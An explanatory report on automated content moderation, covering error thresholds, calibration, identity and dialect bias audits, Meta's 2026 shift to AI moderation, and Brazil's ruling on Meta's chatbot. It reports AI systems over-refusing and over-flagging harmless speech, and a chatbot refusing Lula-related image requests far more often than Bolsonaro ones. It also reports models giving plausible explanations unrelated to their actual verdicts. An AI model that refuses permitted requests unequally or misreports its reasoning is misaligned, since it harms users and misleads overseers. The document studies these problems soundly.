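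A model's written reasoning is useful for spotting obvious misreadings, such as attributing a quoted insult to the person who quoted it, but it may not show how the model reached its verdict. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. In other training runs, models produced plausible explanations that fitted the verdict but had little basis in the policy.

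The reasoning also makes the threshold harder to set. Once a model has written out an argument that a comment breaks the rule, it usually gives that verdict a probability close to 100%. Strong and weak cases then get almost the same number, so no threshold can separate them. In one of Meta's moderation tasks, a threshold strict enough for 90% precision caught only 5% of the violations. When the researchers had the model give a first verdict, answer narrower questions about the evidence and then decide again, it caught 59% at the same precision. Asking a model the same question several times and averaging the answers also helped, but much less.

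Language models are slower and more expensive to run than classifiers, and OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its models that read written rules. OpenAI therefore often uses small, fast classifiers to select material for closer review. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour on large platforms, where language models typically handle sarcasm and other difficult cases.

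Speed matters less on a small site. Gemma processed about 49 posts a minute with Bluesky's full policy in the prompt. At that rate, it would process the newspaper's 1,000 weekly comments in about 20 minutes.

### Why an accurate system can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 comments, and 1% of them are hostile and break its rules. With a low threshold, its software removes 90% of the 10,000 hostile comments, or 9,000, and 2% of the 990,000 harmless ones, or 19,800. It removes more than twice as many harmless comments as hostile ones because so many more of the comments are harmless.

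A higher threshold might catch 60% of the hostile comments and wrongly remove 0.1% of the harmless ones:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hostile comments removed | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Hostile comments missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless comments removed | 19,800 | 990 |
| Precision | 31% | 86% |

Raising the threshold prevents the removal of 18,810 harmless comments but leaves up another 3,000 hostile ones, so it avoids about six wrongful removals for each extra miss. The low threshold is therefore better only if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a wrongful removal.

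Real systems face the same trade-off. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues judged that 27 broke the rules. Google's Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of them but also flagged about 15 acceptable posts, a precision of 55%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a precision of only 31%. Bluesky's own system made no wrongful decisions in the sample, but it caught only 12% of the violations. Twenty-seven violations are too few to rank the systems firmly. Bluesky's categories also cover nudity and graphic images, so a test on insults alone might give different results.

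The same models looked much better on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, where their precision was 87 or 88%. But about 84% of those posts broke the rules, so flagging every post would have given a precision of about 84%. An operator comparing products should ask for results on a random sample of ordinary comments, or run that test on the site's own comments.

Operators should also check what a published error rate is a percentage of. Social Media Today quoted Meta as saying that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta also reported its precision, the share of removals that were correct, and that figure implies that up to about one in eight Instagram removals may have been wrong. Both figures can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. Precision matters more to someone whose comment has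 been removed.

### When to remove a comment

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a comment breaks the rule, *W* the harm from wrongly removing a comment, and *M* the harm from leaving up one that breaks the rule. Assume for now that correct decisions do no harm.

If the site removes the comment, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that it has made a wrongful removal, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If the site leaves the comment up, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Removal is better when

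*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, the site should remove a comment only when the probability of a violation exceeds 80%. The newspaper comment that three independent readers flagged, which had a 72% chance of breaking the rules, would stay up. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. For a credible threat of violence, a miss might be four times as bad as a wrongful removal, and the threshold would fall to 20%. A site should therefore set a separate threshold for each rule.

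The low threshold in the million-comment example fails the 80% test badly. Lowering the threshold removes another 21,810 comments, of which only 3,000 (14%) are hostile. Even the high threshold may be too low, because its 86% precision is an average and comments just above the threshold are probably less likely to be hostile than the rest.

The formula needs a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive a comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that the scores matched the share of readers who found a comment toxic. They also point out that Jigsaw scaled the scores to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, a far higher share than on most sites.

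Because of that scaling, an operator who read a score of 0.8 as "80% likely to break our rules" would remove far too much on a site where toxic comments are rare. Suppose 0.8 did mean an 80% chance of toxicity in the half-toxic dataset. The score would then raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, multiplying them by four. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, the same score would raise the odds from 1 to 99 to only 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. A comment there would need a score above 0.997 to have an 80% chance of being toxic.

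The remedy is to *calibrate* the scores, which means measuring how often comments in each score range break the rule on the site itself. Moderators judge a random sample from each range without seeing the scores. If 60 out of 100 comments that scored between 0.90 and 0.95 broke the rule, the operator should treat a score in that range as a 60% probability of a violation. The operator needs to repeat the check when the model changes or when the mix of comments changes, for instance during an election.

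### Adding a reply as a third option

A site that can reply to comments may do so when it is unsure whether to remove a comment or leave it unanswered. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrongful removal does 4 units of harm and an unanswered hostile comment does 1, as before. An answered hostile comment does 0.5, because the reply repairs half of the harm. Replying to a harmless comment does 0.3, because it wastes time and may offend the writer.

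The expected cost of a reply is 0.5*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.2*p*. Leaving the comment alone costs *p*, so a reply is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.375. Removal costs 4(1 − *p*), so a reply is better than removal when *p* is below about 0.88. Between roughly 38% and 88%, replying is the best of the three. The expected costs at three probabilities show the pattern:

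| Chance that the comment is hostile | Leave | Reply | Remove |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.34 | 3.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.60 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The newspaper comment with three flags falls within the range for replies. Most of the 21,810 comments that the low threshold would add fall outside that range, since only 14% of them are hostile. The site should leave most of the added comments alone, because replying to them all would mean criticizing thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

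Replies can be worth using even if they repair little of the harm. If the other values stay the same, replying is the best option at some probabilities as long as it repairs more than about 8% of the harm. The range of those probabilities is tiny just above 8% and widens as replies repair more of the harm.

Having a moderator check first may be better than any of these. If a check counts as a loss of 0.2 and the moderator is always right, checking has a lower expected loss than replying at every probability, and it is the best choice between 20% and 95%. Real moderators make mistakes, but a small newspaper should still usually have a moderator read a doubtful comment before answering it. Automated replies make more sense on a site with too many doubtful comments for its moderators to read.

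The calculation also put the harm of correctly removing a hostile comment at zero, which many defenders of free speech would dispute. If silencing even a hostile commenter does a harm of 0.5, the same as leaving the comment up with an answer, then replying does less expected harm than removal whenever the probability that the comment is hostile is below 1. Someone who thinks correct removals are harmless would still remove the clearest cases. More accurate software would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over how bad it is to silence someone who did break the rule.

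### Which costs a site can measure

A site can measure how many of its comments are hostile, how often its software is wrong and how long a moderator takes to check a comment. It can also find out whether people stop commenting after a wrongful removal, and run experiments to test whether a reply reduces further abuse.

No experiment can determine how many insults a site should tolerate to avoid silencing one innocent person, so the figure of 4 for a wrongful removal is a value judgement. The 0.5 for an answered comment is partly a value judgement too. A site might find that replies halve the number of later insults, but it would still have to decide how far that makes up for the insult the target has already read. The 0.3 includes the price of a moderator's time, but it also includes the offence of lecturing a gay man about homophobia because of a joke about biscuits, which has no market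 price.

Every threshold implies a judgement about how much worse a wrongful removal is than a miss, even if nobody has discussed it. A platform that removes posts only when a well-calibrated system gives them more than a 95% probability of breaking the rule is acting as though a wrongful removal were 19 times as bad as a miss. Publishing the ratio would let users object to it. Residents who are often insulted may want a lower ratio than people who have had harmless comments removed, and the newspaper could ask both groups before choosing.

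Meta raised its thresholds for automated moderation in January 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said automated scanning had "resulted in too many mistakes", in a statement quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

### Meta's use of language models in 2026

Meta has since handed more decisions to AI. In early 2025 it was using language models for a fairly safe task, taking posts out of the review queue when it was sure they broke no rule. In March 2026 Meta announced that more advanced systems would take over much of the work, but only once they had consistently performed better than its existing methods. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

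By June, Meta was sending about half of human review requests to language models and planned to raise the share to 90% or more for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that this was the reason and pointed to its tests, in which the models made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations.

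Some of Meta's other results support its case. In early tests, its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also credits language models with reducing the share of Facebook views that went to nudity and sexual activity, from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But these results are weak evidence about hostile comments, because it is harder to agree on what counts as hostile than on what counts as nudity.

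Employees have objected to the speed of the change. One told the *Financial Times* that the models still removed or shadowbanned harmless posts and that Meta had too little oversight for such a fast rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise also reports complaints, which Meta rejects, that the company lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance.

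Several employees repeated such concerns to the *Guardian* in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and one employee who tried to raise problems with particular teams found that those teams no longer existed. Harrison Dupré reports that another employee said it had become much harder to reach anybody who could help with a complicated case.

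These employees are anonymous, and some may fear for their own jobs. They gave no error counts to compare with Meta's, so their accounts can't show that the models are worse than humans overall. The accounts are better evidence that mistakes have become harder to correct, because staff would know whether the teams that used to correct them still exist.

### What an average error rate leaves out

Meta's average could differ widely from its record on insults. Suppose human reviewers and a language model each decide the same 1,000 cases, 900 about scams and 100 about possible insults. The humans get 80 scam cases and 20 insult cases wrong, or 100 in total. The model gets 52 scam cases and 35 insult cases wrong, or 87 in total. It makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 75% more on insults.

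An average also doesn't show changes in the kind of mistake. Suppose the humans' 100 mistakes were 50 wrongful removals and 50 misses, and the model's 87 were 60 wrongful removals and 27 misses. If a wrongful removal does 4 units of harm and a miss does 1, the humans' mistakes do 250 units of harm and the model's do 267, even though the model makes fewer mistakes. In its statement, Meta doesn't specify whether its "mistakes" include misses.

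The number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions a system makes. One employee told the *Guardian* that because AI works faster than people, its mistakes can happen at a greater scale. If Meta made twice as many decisions with an error rate 13% lower, it would make 74% more mistakes. It would presumably catch more violations too, so the extra decisions might still be worthwhile, but we couldn't tell that from the lower error rate alone.

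A single model is also more likely to repeat its mistakes. If Meta's human reviewers saw a thousand versions of the biscuits joke, some reviewers would understand it, but one model might misread nearly all of them. The same model would probably give the same answer on appeal, so appeals need a person or at least a different system.

The test figures may not come from the system Meta now uses. Meta gave the same 13% and 10% in June and in November, when it called them the results of its latest tests. In June it was telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Kath and colleagues cite research in which some older language models labelled too many comments abusive and others too few. A threshold that worked well with Gemini could therefore be wrong for Muse Spark.

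A system's measured error rate also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. According to heise, Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals. If Meta also used such decisions as the right answers in its tests, a model that had copied the reviewers' misunderstandings would score well.

A more useful test would give humans and the model the same random sample of posts, and have independent judges assess the decisions without knowing who made them. Meta could then report wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each rule and language. It would also need to break down the results by who wrote the posts, because a model can improve on average while removing more legitimate comments from a particular group.

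## How to tell whose speech an automated system wrongly removes

Suppose the town newspaper's software checks 1,000 comments by gay residents and 1,000 by other readers, and 50 in each group break the rules. It wrongly removes 40 comments by gay residents and 10 by other readers, and it misses 10 rule-breaking comments by gay residents and 40 by other readers. With 50 mistakes in each group, the software is 95% accurate for both, but it is four times as likely to remove an acceptable comment if a gay resident wrote it.

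To find such a gap, the newspaper should work out what share of each group's acceptable comments the software removed. This wrongful removal rate is 4.2% for the gay residents (40 of 950) and 1.1% for everyone else.

A site seldom knows which of its commenters are gay, so researchers usually sort comments by the group they mention, which is easier to see. But anyone can write about gay people, so most audits measure which groups people can write about without losing their comments, and only indirectly whose comments are removed.

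### Identity words

A classifier may score a harmless question like "Is the evening for gay residents still at seven?" as hostile because many of the training examples that contain the word "gay" are insults. In HateXplain, a widely used collection of posts, 85% of the sentences that contained neutral words for minority groups were labelled "hate speech", according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025). A classifier can do well on such data by treating the word itself as a sign of hate, but it will then do badly in the library thread, where nearly everyone mentions gay people.

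*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) cites 2018 work by Dixon and colleagues, who found that classifiers often flagged statements such as "I'm gay".

The most direct test is to change only the identity word and compare the scores. Hartmann and colleagues did this with five commercial services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They used more than 25,000 pairs of artificial sentences and about 9,000 pairs based on real posts. Using "gay" instead of the majority term raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a site removed everything above 0.8, a harmless comment that scored 0.6 with "straight" would score 0.84 with "gay" and be removed. The effect was much weaker for some other groups, and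 sentences with words for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than those with "white".

Developers can reduce this bias by training a model on the same harmless phrases with many different identity words. OpenAI did this, and when Proebsting and colleagues tested its service on such sentences, it wrongly flagged almost none for most groups. But it flagged sentences with words for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people 3.6 times as often as the average sentence in the test. Sentences with words for straight people were also flagged more often than average, so the software may have been reacting to any mention of sexuality.

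### Quoting and condemning an insult

Software that looks for the words of an insult will also remove replies that quote it, such as the one about the chess club.

Shukla and colleagues tested Twitch's AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025 on streams that nobody else could see. One bot posted comments in the live chat, a second recorded which ones appeared, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod held back and why. With its filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest, AutoMod held back 22% of the hateful comments and 16% of the harmless ones.

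Twitch's guidelines allow people to use sensitive words in an empowering way. To test whether AutoMod allows this, the researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write sentences that used them to educate or encourage people. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The researchers chose difficult cases, so AutoMod would block a smaller share of harmless comments overall, but people who answer hate speech often write sentences like these.

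In one pair of messages, AutoMod held back "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but let through a demand for a separate class for trans students so that they would not "gross me out". It also filtered each message without using the rest of the conversation. When the researchers sent 100 hateful messages, AutoMod blocked 35, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. A system that checks each message alone can't tell when a reply is condemning the message above it.

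Commercial services also wrongly flag counterspeech. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of 928 harmless posts that five of these services had flagged and tried to work out why. Counterspeech made up between 6% and 9% of each service's wrongful flags. Those shares depend on how much counterspeech was in the test data, so a site can't use them to estimate how many of its own replies it would lose. Still, none of the five services could reliably tell an insult from an objection to it.

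Poor automation can therefore undermine replies that challenge hostile comments, as well as ordinary conversation. A filter that looks only for slurs might leave up "Keep those people out of the library" and remove the reply "Don't you dare call my neighbours queers". Bystanders would see the demand and think nobody had objected. A site that wants its users to answer hostile comments should send replies containing slurs to a moderator rather than remove them automatically. It shouldn't exempt these replies from review, because people would soon learn to put their insults in quotation marks.

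### Dialects and languages

"Ain't nobody touching him at chess. He be cooking y'all" is a compliment to the chess club organizer, written in African American English. A model may classify it as aggressive if many of the posts its labellers called hateful used similar grammar. Hartmann and colleagues summarize early research by Sap and colleagues, who found that features of African American English were more strongly linked to hate speech labels than features of white-aligned English. Dialect is a better guide than identity words to whose comments are removed, because it is a clue to the writer's own background.

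A dataset can also be much less varied than its size suggests. In one well-known collection of tweets, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well on that collection by learning how one or two prolific bigots write, and then penalize innocent people who write like them.

The problem is worse in languages for which developers have few good examples. If a reader posts condolences in Maghrebi Arabic after a bombing, software trained on little of the dialect may detect the word for "bomb" and not much else. According to leaked Meta documents that EFF describes, the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic content on Facebook.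 The figure is several years old and concerns terrorist content, but researchers in the region told EFF that excessive removal was still a problem five years later.

EFF also cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organization, which found errors and bias in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. Companies had hired too few labellers who spoke these languages, and the languages had changed. A site with readers in several languages should measure its wrongful removals in each one, because good results in English may hide bad results in other languages.

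### The views of the people who label comments

Reasonable people disagree about whether some comments are hateful. "The library should stick to books and leave sexuality out of it" could be a polite way to exclude gay residents or a sincere complaint about what libraries are for. If most labellers mark it as hateful, a system trained on their labels will classify it that way too, and a test based on the same labels will score that as correct.

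An audit's results also depend on how the posts were labelled. When Hartmann and colleagues reread the posts labelled harmless, they thought that 13% of Perspective's apparently wrongful flags and 10% of OpenAI's were for posts that were hateful. The two researchers who did the reading did not always agree with each other, and their agreement score was 0.61, where 1 is perfect.

A site can at least keep each labeller's answer instead of storing only the majority view. If gay and straight labellers disagree about many of the same comments, the site will know that its error rate depends on whom it asks. A community audit goes further and lets the people affected decide which comments were wrongly removed.

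### Which groups lose the most comments

Hartmann and colleagues also compared the services' error rates on posts about eight groups. Google's service had the worst result, on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of subtle hate speech and harmless statements. It flagged 385 of 400 examples about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

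Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of all the harmless examples in the same collection, but it missed 75% of the hateful ones. A service can avoid wrongful removals by removing very little, so a site should also check how often the service misses hateful comments against each group. Otherwise it might choose a service that leaves up a gay resident's jokes only because it also leaves up nearly all insults to him.

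Proebsting and colleagues looked only at wrongful flags. They tested Perspective, the Google and OpenAI services, Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt, and Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to moderate AI conversations. The texts included about 544,000 online comments and sentences from earlier research, and nearly 24,000 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. For each of nine groups, they divided the rate of wrongful flags on texts about the group by the rate on all texts. A result of 1 means that a service wrongly flags texts about the group as often as texts overall, and 2 means twice as often.

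OpenAI's service scored 2.19 on comments about non-Christian religions. It wrongly flagged about 20% of all acceptable comments, so it must have wrongly flagged around 44% of the acceptable comments about these religions. Both rates would probably be lower on an ordinary site, because researchers collect comments that are hard to judge. Perspective did best. It scored close to 1 for most groups, and its worst score was 1.58, for comments about gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. Its developers had worked on the problem for years, which suggests that other companies could reduce the bias too.

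The software made mistakes on speech about more powerful groups as well as minorities. Among the online comments, Llama Guard and Claude both did worst on those about white people, where Llama Guard scored 2.33. Among the longer texts, Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable ones about men. But in every comparison except race, the software did worse on online comments about the less powerful group, and every service had problems with texts about non-Christian religions.

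The reasons for the flags often followed stereotypes. The services were more likely to flag texts about disability for self-harm, texts about sexual orientation for sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. Operators can correct for this. If the newspaper's software keeps removing notices for a disabled residents' group as self-harm, the newspaper can raise the threshold for that category without changing its threshold for insults.

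### Instructions that tilt a model politically

An operator who uses policy-as-prompt can introduce bias with a few words. A model told to moderate as a gay rights campaigner might remove the comment that libraries should stick to books, while one told to moderate as a religious conservative might leave it up.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) at the University of Queensland tested this with six models in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. Three were text models (two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-32B), and three could also read images (Idefics3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL). The researchers had each model answer a 62-question political test as up to 200,000 invented personas, such as teachers, musicians and activists. They then picked 400 personas with extreme results and had the model judge posts as those people. The material included 10,000 text posts and 458 memes.

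The personas barely changed overall accuracy, but they did change the kind of mistakes. The published rates for the larger Llama model make it possible to work out the approximate number of each mistake in the 10,000 text posts:

| | Authoritarian-right personas | Libertarian-left personas |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,540 | 1,850 |
| Hateful posts missed | 570 | 360 |
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 77.9% |

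The left-wing personas flagged about 20% more harmless posts than the right-wing ones, although accuracy differed by only one percentage point. An operator who compared only accuracy would think the two prompts were almost interchangeable.

This alone doesn't show that the personas were partisan, because a stricter moderator will remove more from everybody. The researchers therefore ran another test on 688 hateful posts about political groups. Left-wing personas were more sensitive to hate against the left and right-wing personas to hate against the right, according to the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026). Because all of these posts were hateful, the test shows which attacks a politically biased model would miss, but not whose acceptable political comments it would remove.

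The study also used extreme personas that no sensible newspaper would choose. It shows that instructions can bias a model, but it doesn't measure how biased the model is without them. A real prompt could still introduce a subtler bias, for instance if all its examples of hateful comments were attacks on one party. A newspaper could check its prompt by swapping the party names in test comments and seeing whether the decisions change.

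### Whether newer models have the same faults

None of these four audits covers a model released in 2026. Hartmann and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2024. Shukla and colleagues compared AutoMod with seven older language models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Ministral and DeepSeek R1 families. Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on Bluesky posts, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5, but the precision figures from that test are averages over all authors. The four audits also don't cover Muse Spark, which Meta was adopting for moderation in June 2026.

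Newer models probably make fewer crude mistakes. In one comparison, even older language models given Twitch's guidelines caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful comments, while AutoMod caught 24%. A model that can recognize hateful comments when they contain no slurs should also be better at recognizing when a slur isn't meant hatefully, though a site should test this before relying on it.

There is less reason to expect political bias to disappear. In the Queensland study, personas with similar politics agreed with one another more strongly in the larger models. More capable models are also better at following instructions, including politically biased ones.

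### How to test a charge of political bias

People on the right and the left both accuse platforms of removing their side's comments more often. Removal rates alone don't show whether the software is biased, because they can differ without bias and be equal despite it.

Suppose supporters of Party A and Party B each post 10,000 comments. Party A's supporters break the rules 300 times and Party B's 100 times. The software catches 60% of the violations on both sides. The table shows the result for Party A, and two possible results for Party B:

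| | Party A | Party B, treated equally | Party B, treated worse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-breaking comments removed | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Acceptable comments removed | 97 | 99 | 217 |
| All removals | 277 | 159 | 277 |

If the software treats both parties equally, it removes 1% of each side's acceptable comments. Party A loses far more comments in total, and its supporters may well complain of censorship. In the last column, the two parties lose the same number of comments, which looks fair, but the software removes 2.2% of Party B's acceptable comments, more than twice Party A's rate.

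A count of removals therefore can't show whose comments the software wrongly removes. An investigator needs a random sample of each side's comments, including the ones that stayed up, and judges who decide which comments broke the rules without knowing what the software did. The judges should come from both parties, since people tend to be more forgiving of their own side. Huang, Choi and Wan found this kind of bias among Reddit's moderators.

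Another method is to submit comments that differ only in the party they mention. If the software removes "Party A voters are vermin" but leaves up "Party B voters are vermin", it has treated the same insult differently depending on the party. This test is quick and needs no access to the platform's records, but it covers only the comments the investigator thought of.

Neither method tests the rule itself. If only one side uses a particular insult, a rule against it will affect that side more, even if the software enforces the rule perfectly. More accurate software won't change that, so people who object would have to challenge the rule.

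### The No Kings account and the Florida candidate

In autumn 2026, Meta faced accusations of political bias in the United States and Brazil. The accusations show how hard it is to prove bias from a wrongful removal, although none of the main complaints was about a hate speech filter misreading a comment.

No Kings is a coalition that organizes protests against President Trump. On October 17, during a national day of action to encourage early voting, Meta suspended its Instagram account. Organizers said the account was down for about 90 minutes at the height of the events and that they could not access it for several hours, according to Wallace (2026), *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*.

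Meta admitted the mistake but changed its explanation. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that somebody had used a tool based on Claude to read profiles, posts and hashtags in rapid bursts, which looked like bot traffic. *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) quotes his written statement that this caused Meta's "automated protections to incorrectly take the No Kings Instagram account offline".

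The coalition also said it had received reports, still unproven, that Meta's platforms were restricting other posts about No Kings and early voting. If Stone's second explanation is right, the system reacted to the account's behaviour, not its politics. Meta could test this by showing what happened to other accounts that read pages at the same speed, including accounts that support Trump.

Wallace reports that Meta also took down the page of a Florida candidate for the US Senate, and again said its automation had done so by mistake. One candidate's page is even weaker evidence of bias, because we would need to know how often Meta made the same mistake with other candidates. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta has also wrongly banned people with no political profile, such as a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers.

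Such mistakes do harm even when they have an innocent explanation. If an account goes down for 90 minutes during a protest, restoring it later doesn't make up for the lost time, and an apology the next day is of little use to somebody who was looking for a polling place.

### Lula's complaint in Brazil

The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger in Brazil. On October 10, two weeks before the presidential runoff, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign told the country's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into one calling him "future president". The Portuguese words for "prisoner" and "president" are similar, so the mistranslation could have been an ordinary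 error.

Some of the evidence came from a test like the one with the swapped party names. Journalists asked Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, for the same kind of campaign image for each candidate. It made one for Bolsonaro but refused to make one for Lula, according to Projeto Comprova's *Meta AI gerou imagem com o nome de Flávio* (2026). The newspaper *Diario de Pernambuco* got the same result in its own tests. Guimarães (2026) reports in *Após se recusar a fazer imagem de 'Lula 13'* that the chatbot later began refusing some users' requests for Bolsonaro images too, a change that made the treatment more equal by restricting more people.

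Macia (2026) reports in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens* that, according to Meta's own data, the company's chatbot had refused 98.1% of image requests related to Lula but only 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro. The two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, so the paired tests matter. Together, the data and the paired tests are good evidence that the chatbot treated equal requests unequally. They are only weak evidence about whether Meta also removed or hid comments from Lula's supporters, because refusing to draw a picture is a different decision, probably made by a different system.

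Meta denied favouring Bolsonaro and blamed technical errors. It acknowledged that it had deactivated some of Lula's campaign advertisements by mistake, according to EconoTimes' *Brazil's Electoral Court Fines Meta $1.3 Million in Election Dispute* (2026). The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had admitted in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

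On October 15 the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais a day. Meta listed 17 measures it had taken, including human review within two hours whenever its systems automatically restricted a campaign's advertising account.

On November 10 the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.3 million) for disobeying its orders. Meta had answered late and incompletely, and had not fully carried out some of the orders. The judge who led the case accepted that Meta had reduced the gap in its chatbot's refusals, but said it had not proved that it treated the candidates identically. He also said that it would take much stronger proof to conclude that Meta had deliberately tried to influence the election. Lula's claim that Meta intended to help his opponent therefore remains an allegation.

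The court kept the technical documents about Meta's algorithms secret, so outsiders still can't use them to check whether technical errors explain the difference. Lula's campaign may read much of what Meta submitted, but not the parts the court treated as trade secrets.

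## How a community can audit an automated system

Most people who suspect a moderation system of bias can't demand the company's internal documents, but they can test the system from outside by submitting comments, recording what happens to each one and looking for a pattern. Researchers call this an *algorithm audit*. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), experts run most audits and can miss problems that ordinary users soon notice, because experts may lack the cultural knowledge to know where to look.

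In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) describe a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once. It used a word that is British slang for a cigarette and also a slur for gay men. Perspective API gave the post a high score for attacking a group, but few of the LGBTQ+ people who read it would have reported it.

Suppose some gay residents think the town newspaper's software removes too many of their comments, and the newspaper lets them test it.

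### Choosing a question and collecting comments

The residents should first agree on one specific question and write it down, such as whether the software removes acceptable comments by gay residents more often than acceptable comments by other readers. "Is the software homophobic?" is too vague, because it could refer to wrongful removals, to hostile comments the software misses or to the rule itself. Asking many questions at once also produces false alarms. If the software treats everyone alike and the residents make 20 separate comparisons, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look like a real difference by the usual 95% standard.

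Next they need real comments from both groups. Volunteers can say which group they belong to and should hand over everything they posted in a particular month, because people asked for "some examples" will tend to remember the comments that were removed. Copying comments from the public threads would cause the opposite problem, since the ones the software removed are no longer there.

The two sets of comments should come from the same articles if possible. If the gay residents mostly wrote about the library evening and the other readers mostly wrote about parking, any gap between the sets might be due to the topic. The residents should also remove names before anyone else reads the comments, since some of the volunteers may not be openly gay.

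### Labelling the comments

Several community members then judge each comment without knowing what the software did with it. An odd number of judges prevents ties. The same people should judge both sets, because a lenient panel for one group and a strict panel for the other would create a gap that the software didn't cause.

Labellers need to judge separately whether a comment breaks the newspaper's written rule and whether they would want it removed. If the software removes comments that break the rule but that the labellers would keep, the residents should complain about the rule.

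People from the same community often disagree about how to judge a post. Chance and colleagues had Black, LGBTQ+ and women labellers judge posts containing slurs that members of their own communities have reclaimed. The average agreement scores for the three slurs were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21, not far above what random labelling would produce. One labeller took a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

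The residents should therefore keep every label. They can then calculate the results twice, once for comments that a majority accepted and once for those that everyone accepted. A gap that appears both times doesn't depend on the disputed comments.

### Comparing the groups

The residents now submit every comment to the software with its usual settings, along with the surrounding thread if the software normally receives it. They should write down the date, version, threshold and any prompt. A language model may give different answers to the same comment, so they should submit each one several times.

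Suppose the labellers accepted 200 comments from each group. The software removes 30 of the gay residents' comments (15%) and 14 of the other readers' (7%), a gap of 8 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, since a different month's comments would have given slightly different rates. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 200) ≈ 0.031,

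or 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gap, so it runs from about 2 to 14 points. The residents have good evidence of a gap but only a rough idea of its size.

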